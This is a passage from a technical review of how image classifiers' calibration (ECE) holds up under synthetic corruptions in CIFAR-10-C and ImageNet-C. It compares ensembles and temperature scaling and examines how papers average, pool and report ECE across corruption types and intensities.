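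Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to Corruption in Pre-trained Bayesian Neural Networks*, confirmed that plain Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse than ensembles at every corruption intensity in CIFAR-10-C. They then adjusted the network's internal signals so that their averages and spatial correlations matched those from training. This raised accuracy at the highest intensity by 24.6 percentage points for the Bayesian network and by 12.4 for the ensemble, and the two then performed about equally. The adjustment needs a batch of similarly corrupted test images, which none of the seven methods in the 2019 comparison used.

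Combining the two approaches isn't clearly better either. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that large ensembles of ordinary networks consistently beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on clean data, but the Bayesian ensembles did better on data from outside the training distribution.

### A rerun with cheaper ensembles

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the image comparison. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with five random seeds per method, and tested them on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C at intensity 5. They added BatchEnsemble to the familiar methods. It is meant to give the benefits of an ensemble while using little more compute and memory than one network.

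| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Accuracy at intensity 5 | ECE at intensity 5 | NLL at intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 | 2.545 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 2.054 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 | 1.682 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 | 2.357 |

The three older methods rank in the same order as in the 2019 results for heavy corruption. The deep ensemble's ECE is 11.7 points lower than the single network's, but its accuracy is only 1.7 points higher, so most of the improvement must come from lower confidence. The ensemble is still badly calibrated, with an ECE of more than 20%.

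BatchEnsemble's ECE barely differs from the single network's, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The method's members share one set of weights, and each member rescales every weight by two factors of its own, one for the weight's row and one for its column. For a layer of 512 by 512 weights, four members need about 266,000 numbers, while four separate networks would need over a million. Sharing weights also keeps the members' predictions similar. Their disagreement at intensity 5 was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions.

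Yeming Wen and colleagues, who introduced BatchEnsemble in 2020, had reported stronger results with wider, deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale. Their result is good evidence against BatchEnsemble for small networks with short training, but larger ones still need to be tested.

Ordinary deep ensembles have also become harder to use, because many people now fine-tune a large pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that fine-tuning and running several such networks can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and that members fine-tuned from the same pretrained network tend to be too similar to help much. The 2019 ensembles avoided this similarity because each member was trained from scratch.

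Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used satellite and aerial images to test an ensemble that needs much less computation. They left a pretrained network unchanged and trained five simple classifiers on its output. Neither this ensemble nor temperature scaling could make up for the loss of calibration under synthetic clouds, noise and blur. All five classifiers received the same features, so the result is only weak evidence about ensembles of fully separate networks.

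### Does good calibration on clean images carry over?

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on clean data doesn't usually lead to better calibration under shift. Minderer and colleagues seem to contradict this with their comparison of 180 models from 16 families, ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network, to Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions. The two non-convolutional families lost calibration more slowly than the others as ImageNet-C intensity rose. Across architectures, the models that were best calibrated on clean images were also among the best calibrated on several shifted test sets.

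Both findings can be true because the two studies varied different things. The 2019 study mostly held the architecture fixed and changed how the probabilities were produced. Temperature scaling is the clearest example. The scaled and unscaled networks have the same weights and predict the same classes, so the fitted temperature can remove most of the calibration error on clean images without changing how fog affects the network's internal features. In such a comparison, low ECE on clean images is little evidence of robustness. Different architectures, trained in different ways, can differ in how fog affects their internal features, so a design that does well on clean images may also do better on corrupted ones.

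The range of models also matters. Large differences among 16 families of very different quality can persist when the test set changes, but corruption can easily reverse the small differences between seven versions of one ResNet on clean images.

Minderer and colleagues also make a narrower claim than that clean ECE predicts shifted ECE. Much of their evidence concerns models that no other model beats on both accuracy and calibration. Models that met this condition on clean ImageNet also met it on other test sets. Comparing models on accuracy and ECE together is safer than ranking them by ECE alone, because the bias of the ECE estimate depends on accuracy.

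Later evidence is weaker for ECE alone. Abe and colleagues found little correlation between the clean and shifted ECE of single networks, but they found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 when they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, which gives large gaps more weight. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 pretrained networks by ECE on clean satellite and aerial images and again under synthetic cloud of intensity 3. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

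That low figure doesn't necessarily refute the 2021 result, because the networks in the satellite study were nearly tied on clean images. Their average ECE was 0.034 for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.038 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Small random differences could therefore reorder them, and with only 16 networks the estimate of tau is imprecise. The rankings at cloud intensities 3 and 5 agreed fairly well, with a tau of 0.72, so for choosing among similar networks, testing on moderately corrupted images was far more informative about severe corruption than testing on clean ones.

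Researchers also disagree about why newer networks hold their calibration better. Minderer and colleagues point to architecture, because increasing one family's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left its ECE after temperature scaling almost unchanged. Hekler and colleagues suspect training instead. When they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with corruption again, although the architectures were the same. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) likewise credits pretraining. It also finds that calibration tends to worsen as models get larger, whereas Minderer and colleagues found that larger models were usually better calibrated under shift.

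## Why average over corruption types at a fixed intensity?

Averaging the 16 ECE values behind each box in the 2019 study's main figure gives a single number that fits in a table and can be plotted against intensity. Pooling the predictions before computing ECE, or weighting the corruption types unequally, could give a different number.

### The formula and the procedure

For K corruption types and an intensity s from 1 to 5, the mean ECE at fixed intensity is

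M(s) = (1/K) × Σ_c ECE(c, s)

where ECE(c, s) is the ECE on test images damaged by corruption type c at intensity s, and the sum runs over all K types. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, define the same average for any collection of test sets. They apply it to ImageNet-C with each pairing of type and intensity as a separate set. M(s) includes only the sets at one intensity.

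The procedure from predictions to a curve is short:

1. Train the classifier on clean images, and fit any temperature on clean held-out images.
2. For each corruption type and intensity, run the classifier on the corrupted test set. Record the confidence of each prediction and whether it is correct.
3. Sort the predictions of each test set into bins, using the same bin edges for every set, and compute ECE(c, s).
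4. At each intensity, average the K values to get M(s).
5. Repeat with networks trained from other random starts, then report the mean and spread of M(s) over these runs.
6. Plot M(s) against s, with the ECE on clean images at s = 0.

Step 5 has to average the runs' values of M(s), because averaging their predicted probabilities would turn the separate networks into a deep ensemble.

*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a curve for small transformers on CIFAR-10-C. A transformer combines information from different parts of an image through a step called attention. Two of the versions below treat that step as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each output.

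| Attention | Clean | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.164 | 0.209 |
| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| Random-feature Gaussian process | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.160 |

The sparse version has the lowest ECE on clean images, but the random-feature version has a slightly lower ECE than the sparse version at intensities 1 to 4. At intensity 5 the two are nearly equal. A table with only the clean ECE, or only the ECE at intensity 5, would not show this change in ranking.

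### What the average is good for

Mahfoozi and colleagues write that the reason for averaging is to separate the effect of stronger corruption "from the idiosyncrasies of individual corruption types".

The same corruption types and photographs appear at every intensity, so the difference between M(4) and M(3) is the average of K differences, each within one corruption type. For example, fog at intensity 4 is compared only with fog at intensity 3.

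Averaging over corruption types at a fixed intensity is useful because the intensity scale isn't consistent across types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adds six simulated sensor and transmission faults to four of the benchmark's corruptions. The paper adjusts the strength of the new faults using two measures of image similarity, but at intensity 5 they are still often harsher than the original corruptions. M(3), the average at intensity 3, therefore mixes easier and harder damage, although the slope of the curve still compares the same corruption types across intensities.

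Averaging also preserves paired differences between methods, which box plots lose. If one method's value is one percentage point higher than another's on every corruption type, its M(s) is also exactly one point higher.

Averaging limits the influence of any single corruption type. If a method's ECE on one of 15 types rises from 0.10 to 0.40, M(s) rises by only 0.02, but a test on that type alone would show four times the calibration error.

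That sensitivity also allows selective reporting. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a standard benchmark would prevent shifting evaluation criteria and cherry-picked results, and averaging over a fixed list of corruption types helps with this. It works only if everyone uses the same list, since an author who can drop types from the average can still keep the favourable ones.

Even with a fixed list of corruption types, a method can have the best average because of a large gain on a few of them. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports both the average ECE at each intensity and the results for each corruption type in CIFAR-100-C, so readers can check that the proposed method's advantage isn't confined to a few types.

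### Why the intensity stays fixed

Averaging over all intensities as well would give one number per method instead of five. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) does this with a measure called cECE. Hendrycks and Dietterich also combine the five intensities in their summary of classification errors, to cover the whole range from harmless to destructive corruption.

Averaging over all the test sets at once can make two very different failures look alike. Suppose there are 16 corruption types at five intensities, giving 80 test sets, and two methods whose ECE is either 0.05 or 0.30 on each set. Method A has an ECE of 0.30 on six types at every intensity, which makes 30 sets. Method B has an ECE of 0.30 on all 16 types, but only at intensities 4 and 5, which makes 32 sets.

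Over all 80 test sets, methods A and B both have a 25th percentile and a median of 0.05 and a 75th percentile of 0.30, so quartiles like those in the 2019 appendix don't show any difference between them. Their overall means are also nearly equal, at 0.144 for A and 0.150 for B.

M(s) is flat at 0.144 for method A, while for method B it stays at 0.05 up to intensity 3 and then jumps to 0.30. B is therefore the better choice for someone whose camera produces only mildly damaged pictures. The flat curve shows that A's problem doesn't depend on intensity, but finding the six corruption types responsible still requires the separate ECEs.

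A compromise is to group neighbouring intensities. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study of methods that adjust a network while it is in use, reports average changes in accuracy for intensities 1 and 2 together, for 3 alone, and for 4 and 5 together. This shortens the table and still separates mild from severe damage.

### Averaging the ECEs or pooling the predictions

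Another way to get one number per intensity is to pool the predictions for all corruption types and compute the ECE once. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) builds its test sets this way, merging all 15 types at a given intensity into one set. An ECE computed on such a set, called a pooled ECE, can be much lower than the mean of the per-type ECEs.

Suppose a model classifies 100 foggy pictures and 100 brightened pictures, and every prediction has a confidence of 0.80. The model is correct on 60% of the foggy pictures and 95% of the brightened ones.

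| Test set | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
| Brightness | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.150 |
| Mean of the two ECEs | – | – | 0.175 |
| Both sets pooled | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.025 |

The mean of the ECEs for each corruption type is seven times the ECE of the pooled images, because overconfidence on the foggy images and underconfidence on the brightened ones almost cancel when they fall in the same bin.

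Pooling can never make the ECE larger than the mean if all the test sets have the same size and use the same bins. Let each of K sets contain N pictures. For type c and bin m, let D(c, m) be the number of correct predictions minus the sum of their confidences, so that ECE(c) = Σ_m |D(c, m)| / N. Then

pooled ECE = Σ_m |Σ_c D(c, m)| / (KN)

≤ Σ_m Σ_c |D(c, m)| / (KN) = (1/K) × Σ_c ECE(c) = mean ECE.

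The second line uses the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The two measures are equal when no bin has one corruption type that is overconfident and another that is underconfident.

The pooled ECE is guaranteed not to exceed the mean of the separate ECEs only if the test sets are the same size and use the same bins. If 900 foggy pictures have an ECE of 0.20 and 100 brightened ones have an ECE of zero, the pooled ECE can be 0.18, although the plain mean is 0.10. Weighting the mean by the size of each set restores the guarantee. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023), a work on fairness between geographic groups, proves the corresponding result for the overall gap between predictions and outcomes. The pooled ECE can also exceed the mean if each test set has its own quantile bins, because the pooled set's bin edges may separate errors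 that cancelled within the individual sets.

Accuracy, Brier score and NLL don't have this complication because each is an average over images, so pooling sets of equal size gives the same result as averaging their separate scores. ECE differs because it takes absolute values after grouping the predictions.

How much pooling matters depends on the classifier. A network that is overconfident on every corruption type will have similar mean and pooled ECEs. The two should differ more for a network recalibrated with a single temperature on a mixture of corruptions, because it tends to remain overconfident on the hard types and become underconfident on the easy ones.

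Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C data from all corruption types and intensities together. Calibration looked good on the pooled data but was much worse on individual sets, such as the one with Gaussian noise at intensity 5. They then used the network's internal features to predict a separate temperature for each image. On the kinds of sets used for fitting, this lowered the mean ECE from 5.8% with a single temperature to 3.8%.

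Khan and Misri (2026) give an example from text in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*. They tested Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses from a list of options, on 1,065 questions. The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the mean ECE over four groups of questions was 0.143. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with many options and underconfident by 0.05 on the largest group, questions with three to five options.

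Cancellation probably explains only part of that difference. The smallest group had 25 questions and the largest had 681, but both counted equally in the mean. ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because chance alone makes accuracy differ from confidence in each bin. Khan and Misri's simulations show that a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE as high as 0.20 on the group of 25.

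This bias is much smaller on the image benchmarks. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected ECE below 0.02 on the 10,000 images of a CIFAR-10-C test set and below 0.01 on the 50,000 images of an ImageNet-C set. The bias can still matter when two methods differ by less than 0.01 in ECE.

A third procedure, used by Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, falls between the other two. They apply each type of distortion at ten strengths, pool the strengths to compute one ECE per type, and then average over types. This prevents errors on fog from cancelling errors on noise, but errors on mild fog can still cancel errors on dense fog.

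That possibility affects how to read their main result. They recalibrate networks on images with varying amounts of added noise, which reduced the mean ECE of temperature scaling from 0.158 to 0.053 for one CIFAR-10 network. A single temperature can't suit every strength, and pooling the strengths would hide some of the remaining error. Computing the ECE at each strength would show how much error is hidden.

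Separating the corruption types doesn't remove all cancellation, because a classifier can be overconfident on foggy cats and underconfident on foggy dogs. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can only lower the measured calibration error, apart from sampling noise. For one recalibrated ImageNet network, the error measured with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

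Even with finer bins, the ECE can miss errors, because two images with the same confidence can have different chances of being classified correctly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error the grouping loss and find it in modern image and language networks, notably under distribution shift. Computing the ECE separately for each corruption type reveals the part of this variation that lies between types.

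Which measure is better depends on the mix of images the classifier receives. If an online service receives equal numbers of foggy and brightened pictures and can't tell them apart, 77.5% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct, and the pooled ECE of 0.025 describes its calibration accurately. In a car that drives through fog for an hour, the classifier gets only 60% of such answers right, and its better results on bright days don't help the passengers. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that confidence should be reliable in each hospital, not just across all of them.

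### What equal weights assume

M(s) is the expected ECE under one corruption type drawn uniformly from the list and applied at intensity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average weighted by approximate real-world frequencies, but their benchmark weights its 15 types equally. Equal weights are reasonable for a general benchmark because the frequencies differ from one use to another and nobody knows them all.

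The weights can be far off for a particular deployment. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) covers 39,181 photographs that blind people took with a phone app to get descriptions of what was in front of them. Five people labelled the flaws in each photograph, and a flaw counted if at least two of them chose it. Blur affected 41.0% of the photographs, while 5.3% were too bright and 5.6% were too dark.

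Blur was almost eight times as common as excessive brightness. The 15-type benchmark has four blur types and one brightness type, so blur gets only four times the weight of brightness. The most common flaw was poor framing, at 55.6%, which the benchmark doesn't include. Flaws also tended to occur together, whereas ImageNet-C applies one main corruption at a time.

Weighting each corruption type equally also gives more weight to kinds of damage that several types share. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained otherwise identical networks on different corruptions and measured how much training on one type improved accuracy on another. The three noises overlapped strongly, and the types that damage texture, which include the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, also overlapped considerably.

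A method that copes well with noise in general can thus be credited three times. One of the robust networks that Laugros and colleagues tested lowered the benchmark's error score by 21 points on a group of noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 points on the remaining types. These results are for accuracy, and the overlap may differ for calibration. Averaging within the four families first wouldn't help much, since the families are nearly equal in size, and it would raise the weight of noise from 20% to 25%.

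### Median, maximum and weighted mean

Other summaries of the same values are useful for different questions. The invented example below covers two methods and five corruption types at one intensity. The last column gives the weights for a camera used mostly in low light, where noise is common.

| Corruption type | ECE, method A | ECE, method B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
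| Motion blur | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Brightness | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | 0.13 | 0.14 | |
| **Median** | 0.12 | 0.16 | |
| **Maximum** | 0.30 | 0.18 | |
| **Weighted mean** | 0.22 | 0.16 | |

Method A wins on the mean and the median, and method B on the maximum and the weighted mean.

The median describes a typical corruption type and is not affected by one extreme value, which makes it useful if a single type is broken or unrealistic. But with 15 types, the seven worst values could rise to any level without changing the median. The 2019 box plots already show both the median and the maximum.

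The maximum over corruption types suits applications in which any badly calibrated condition is unacceptable. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image models, reports it alongside the mean. For one model on the APTOS collection of retinal photographs, corruption raised the ECE by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. But the maximum depends on a single test set. It also can only stay the same or rise as researchers add corruption types, so maxima from papers that use different lists of types can't be compared fairly.

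A weighted mean best matches a known deployment if someone has measured how often each corruption occurs there and how strong it usually is. Few developers have this data, and choosing weights after seeing the results would allow the cherry-picking that a fixed list is meant to prevent.

If a paper includes a table of the ECE for every corruption type and intensity, readers can compute whichever of the four summaries they prefer. But to compute pooled ECE, they need the predictions themselves, or at least the size and direction of the gap in each bin.

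## How have later papers adopted or changed the protocol?

Later researchers mostly kept the corrupted test sets of the 2019 study and changed how they summarised the results. In 2020 the mean over corruption types was an extra mark on a box plot, and by 2023 it was the main number reported in a paper that credited it to Ovadia and colleagues. Researchers have also changed which corruption types and intensities they include, which images they use to fit a temperature, and what they vary between repeated runs, so two numbers with the same label can measure different things.

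### From box plot to mean

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) kept the box plot in *BatchEnsemble*. For each method and intensity on CIFAR-10-C, they drew the quartiles of the ECE over corruption types, with bars reaching to the lowest and highest values. They mention the mean only in the text, where they write that BatchEnsemble has better "average calibration" than dropout as intensity increases. They used four networks per ensemble and eight dropout samples, compared with ten and 128 in the 2019 study. They describe CIFAR-10-C as having over 30 types of corruption, although it has 19.

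Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, stayed closer to the original test. They used 16 corruption types at five intensities. For six of the seven original methods, they evaluated the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had released. They trained only the seventh, variational networks (SVI), and their own method, SVI-AvUC, which penalises confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones during training. Their box plots add the mean to the quartiles, and their appendix lists both at intensity 5.

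Those lists give the original networks' mean ECE at intensity 5, which the 2019 paper's tables don't show separately because they combine all five intensities.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, median | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.315 | 0.302 | 0.194 | 0.174 |
| Temp scaling | 0.199 | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| Ensembles | 0.161 | 0.105 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
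| Dropout | 0.241 | 0.189 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| LL-Dropout | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.161 | 0.145 |
| LL-SVI | 0.327 | 0.308 | 0.187 | 0.168 |

Ensembles rank first in every column, so the main 2019 result holds with either the mean or the median. Some lower rankings change with the summary used. On CIFAR-10-C, dropout has a better median than temperature scaling over all 80 test sets (0.034 against 0.049), but temperature scaling has a better mean at intensity 5 (0.199 against 0.241).

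Whether a paper reports the mean or the median also affects how Krishnan and Tickoo's own method compares with the ensembles. On CIFAR-10-C at intensity 5, SVI-AvUC does clearly better than the ensembles on the mean (0.137 against 0.161) but slightly worse on the median (0.111 against 0.105).

Krishnan and Tickoo reduced each method's curve to a rank correlation between corruption intensity and calibration error. A value of 1 means the error rises at every step, and they treat a value near 0 as a sign of robustness. On ImageNet-C, the correlation is 1.0 for the vanilla network, 0.6 for ensembles and 0.31 for SVI-AvUC.

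This statistic is hard to interpret because it ignores the size of the error. A network whose ECE stays near 20% at every intensity could score close to 0. It is also coarse. The published values are all consistent with a calculation over six points (clean images and five intensities), where swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, however small the difference between the two errors.

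Curves of the mean over 15 corruption types, with error bars showing the standard deviation between types, also date from 2020. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) plotted the mean ECE at each intensity in the main text and moved the box plot to the appendix. The main text therefore gives one value per method and intensity and does not show how much the corruption types differ.

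### The mean becomes "the protocol"

In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) used only intensity 5 in their main comparison, instead of all five intensities. Their table gives the mean ECE over 16 corruption types for CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They say in the caption that this follows the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues, and in the text they also credit Krishnan and Tickoo.

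The second credit is more accurate for the mean, since Krishnan and Tickoo published the averages. Zou and colleagues' appendix tables have the same layout as theirs, with the lower quartile, median, mean and upper quartile at intensity 5. The figures for the older methods agree to four decimal places, except that the ensembles' median on CIFAR-10-C is 0.1045 in the 2020 paper and 0.1054 in the 2023 one, which looks like a copying slip.

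A more serious error is that the main table swaps the uncalibrated network's means on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The correct values, given in the appendix and by Krishnan and Tickoo, are 0.3151 and 0.1942 respectively. The swap makes the uncalibrated network appear to do better than SVI (0.2389) on CIFAR-10-C, when it actually does worse. It also makes the new method appear to cut the error on ImageNet-C from 0.315 to 0.048, when the correct starting value is 0.194.

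The table also labels its values as percentages although they are fractions, so 0.1272 means 12.7%. The text gives the improvement on CIFAR-10-C as 11.18 points, but the table's values give 21.10. A slightly different value elsewhere in the appendix gives 21.18, so the first digit in the text is probably wrong. The full appendix tables are a better source for citing these results.

The copied baselines are also a problem because the old and new methods use different networks. Zou and colleagues trained their own ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, whereas the figures for the vanilla network come from the 2019 predictions. Their method builds on Spline, which corrects confidence with a fitted curve. Spline alone has a mean ECE of 0.338 on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.315 for the vanilla network. That could mean Spline worsens calibration on badly corrupted images, or that the new ResNet-20 was worse calibrated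 to begin with. Comparing Spline with and without the new method avoids this uncertainty.

The tables in Zou and colleagues' paper keep part of the spread that the box plots showed, reporting quartiles but not the minimum and maximum. Their method mixes two corrections, one fitted on ordinary images and one on a set of mostly misclassified images. Combined with Spline, it has the lowest mean on CIFAR-10-C, 0.127 against 0.137 for SVI-AvUC. Its lower quartile is worse (0.078 against 0.040) but its upper quartile is much better (0.152 against 0.230), so its advantage comes from the corruption types that cause the largest errors, though the quartiles don't identify those types.

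### Leaving out corruption types

Salvador and colleagues started from 16 corruption types and removed four. They removed brightness, contrast and saturation because they used downloaded networks that other people had trained with random changes to all three. Testing on those corruptions would have broken the benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions. They also removed pixelation, because their method fits temperatures on pixelated images.

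The remaining 12 types test that method more fairly, but their mean isn't comparable with a mean over 16. Suppose a network has a mean ECE of 0.20 over 16 types, and the four removed types average 0.08. The mean over the other 12 is then (16 × 0.20 − 4 × 0.08) / 12 = 0.24. The network looks worse, although its predictions haven't changed. If the removed types were unusually hard, the mean would fall instead.

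Salvador and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on choosing pixelation. They repeated the evaluation with other corruptions in its place, each time leaving the chosen one out of the test, and found that the choice made little difference overall. Each repetition therefore averaged over a slightly different set of corruption types.

A downloaded network may already have been trained on some of the test corruptions. Ovadia and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own networks, but researchers who use public ones need to read the training recipe to find out which corruption types are new to the network.

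### One intensity, or all of them together

Reporting only intensity 5 makes a table shorter, but it favours methods designed for severe damage. Zou and colleagues give an example in their appendix, which reports the average ECE of a ResNet-152 at every intensity of ImageNet-C. The results include Tomani and colleagues' method, which fits the correction on artificially noisy images.

| Method | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 | Mean of the five |
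|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 6.1% | 7.9% | 9.8% | 12.4% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| Temperature fitted on noisy images | 9.3% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

At intensity 5, fitting the temperature on noisy images beats ordinary temperature scaling by 3.3 percentage points, but at intensity 1 it is worse than leaving the network uncorrected. It is also worse than ordinary temperature scaling when averaged over all five intensities, so the ranking of the two methods depends on whether a paper reports the average or only intensity 5.

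Uncertainty Baselines is a software library from Google and several universities. A 2021 Google Research blog post, *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, describes it as a successor that merges several popular benchmarks, including the 2019 benchmark of Ovadia et al. For each of eight methods, *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) reports one accuracy and one ECE for the whole of ImageNet-C.

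They don't explain how they combined the corruption types and intensities. They most likely used cECE, the plain average over every pairing of type and intensity. Pooling all the predictions before computing the ECE would also give one number per method, but that number could be much lower.

All results in Uncertainty Baselines are averages over ten runs, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, while the 2019 ImageNet release contains one set of predictions per method. The library also includes the training code and saved networks, so a user can compute the ECE for each corruption type and intensity instead of relying on the combined figure.

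### Calibration images, bins and repeated runs

Researchers have used different sets of labelled images to fit a temperature. Salvador and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the test images for fitting and tested on corrupted versions of the rest. No photograph is used for both fitting and testing, but the CIFAR-10-C test sets shrink from 10,000 images to 5,000. Zou and colleagues held out 5,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and used half of the official validation set, 25,000 images, for ImageNet.

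Krishnan and Tickoo fitted their temperatures on 50,000 images from the ImageNet training set. For one experiment they downloaded a pretrained ResNet-50, which had presumably been trained on those same images. Networks are usually more accurate on their training images, so a temperature fitted on them will tend to be too low and leave some overconfidence uncorrected on new images.

The papers also bin predictions differently. Zou and colleagues used 10 bins for CIFAR-10-C and 25 for ImageNet-C. Salvador and colleagues used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions, because an accurate network makes few low-confidence predictions and would leave equal-width bins in that range nearly empty. Krishnan and Tickoo used equal-width bins.

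These choices matter little for a badly calibrated network. If a network is overconfident by about 20 points at every level of confidence, any set of bins gives an ECE of about 0.20. The choices matter more when the true error is small, because the upward bias of the ECE is then a larger share of the measured value. With 15 equally full bins, that bias can reach about 0.022 on Salvador and colleagues' smaller test sets of 5,000 images. Many methods differ by about that much at intensity 1, but few do at intensity 5.

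"Five seeds" can also refer to different sources of variation. Zamyatin and colleagues trained five networks per method, so their confidence intervals reflect variation between training runs. Zou and colleagues kept the same classifier and used five seeds to select the set of mostly misclassified images and to shuffle it during fitting.

The results barely change across such repetitions. With temperature scaling on ImageNetV2, the new method has an ECE of 3.56% with a standard deviation of 0.003 percentage points. Zou and colleagues' significance tests give p-values as small as about 10⁻²², which show that the improvement for this classifier isn't due to the random choice of calibration images. The tests don't measure variation from training, so the improvement could still be larger or smaller for a second ResNet-152 trained from another random start.

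### Methods that look at the test set first

Some newer methods first use the unlabelled test set as a whole, whereas the seven methods in the 2019 study process each image separately. Salvador and colleagues' main method fits one temperature on a clean calibration set and one on each of five calibration sets pixelated at different intensities. It then computes the average confidence on the test set, finds the calibration set with the closest average, and applies that set's temperature. Zou and colleagues also use average confidence, to set the weights of their two corrections.

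Neither method needs many images for this step. Salvador and colleagues got similar results with a random sample of 100 test images, and Zou and colleagues did so with batches of 64 or more.

The benchmark suits these methods because each test set contains one corruption type at one intensity. If the model's average confidence on a foggy test set is low, the method can apply a strong correction to the whole set. A camera that alternates between clear and foggy scenes would produce a mixed batch with an intermediate average, and the method would correct the clear images too much and the foggy ones too little.

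Testing each corruption type separately changes the predictions of methods that adapt to the test set, whereas the older methods predict the same thing in any order, so only the summary of their results is affected. A fair comparison should therefore include a test with the corruption types shuffled together. Salvador and colleagues' simpler variant, which fits a single temperature on the clean and pixelated images together, would make the same predictions with or without shuffling. It improves on ordinary temperature scaling at high corruption intensities but does worse at low ones.

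### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers don't all use the same format (see the last four rows of the table below). Two of the papers average over all 19 corruption types.

Using all 19 corruption types is simpler in one respect, because everyone who averages over the full set uses the same list. But the full set includes the four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning, so researchers have no separate corruptions for choosing settings.

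| Paper | Corruption types | Intensities | Summary of the ECE | Bins and repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues (2019) | 16 | Each in the figures, all together in the tables | Box plots, quartiles | Bins unspecified; five trained models on CIFAR-10, one on ImageNet |
| Wen and colleagues (2020) | Those of CIFAR-10-C | Each | Box plots | Equal-width bins |
| Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) | 16 | Each in the figures, 5 in the full tables | Box plots with the mean, quartiles | Equal-width bins; 2019 predictions for six methods |
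| Salvador and colleagues (2021) | 12 | Each | Mean, with box plots in the appendix | 15 equally full bins; one public network per dataset |
| Nado and colleagues (2021) | Those of ImageNet-C | Combined | One value per method | Ten runs |
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | 16 | 5 in the main table | Mean, with quartiles in the appendix | 10 bins for CIFAR-10-C, 25 for ImageNet-C; five draws of calibration images |
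| Hekler and colleagues (2025) | 19 | Each | Mean | – |
| Mahfoozi and colleagues (2026) | 19 | Each | Mean | Five seeds, confidence intervals |
| Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) | Those of CIFAR-10-C | 5 | One value per method | Five training runs, confidence intervals |
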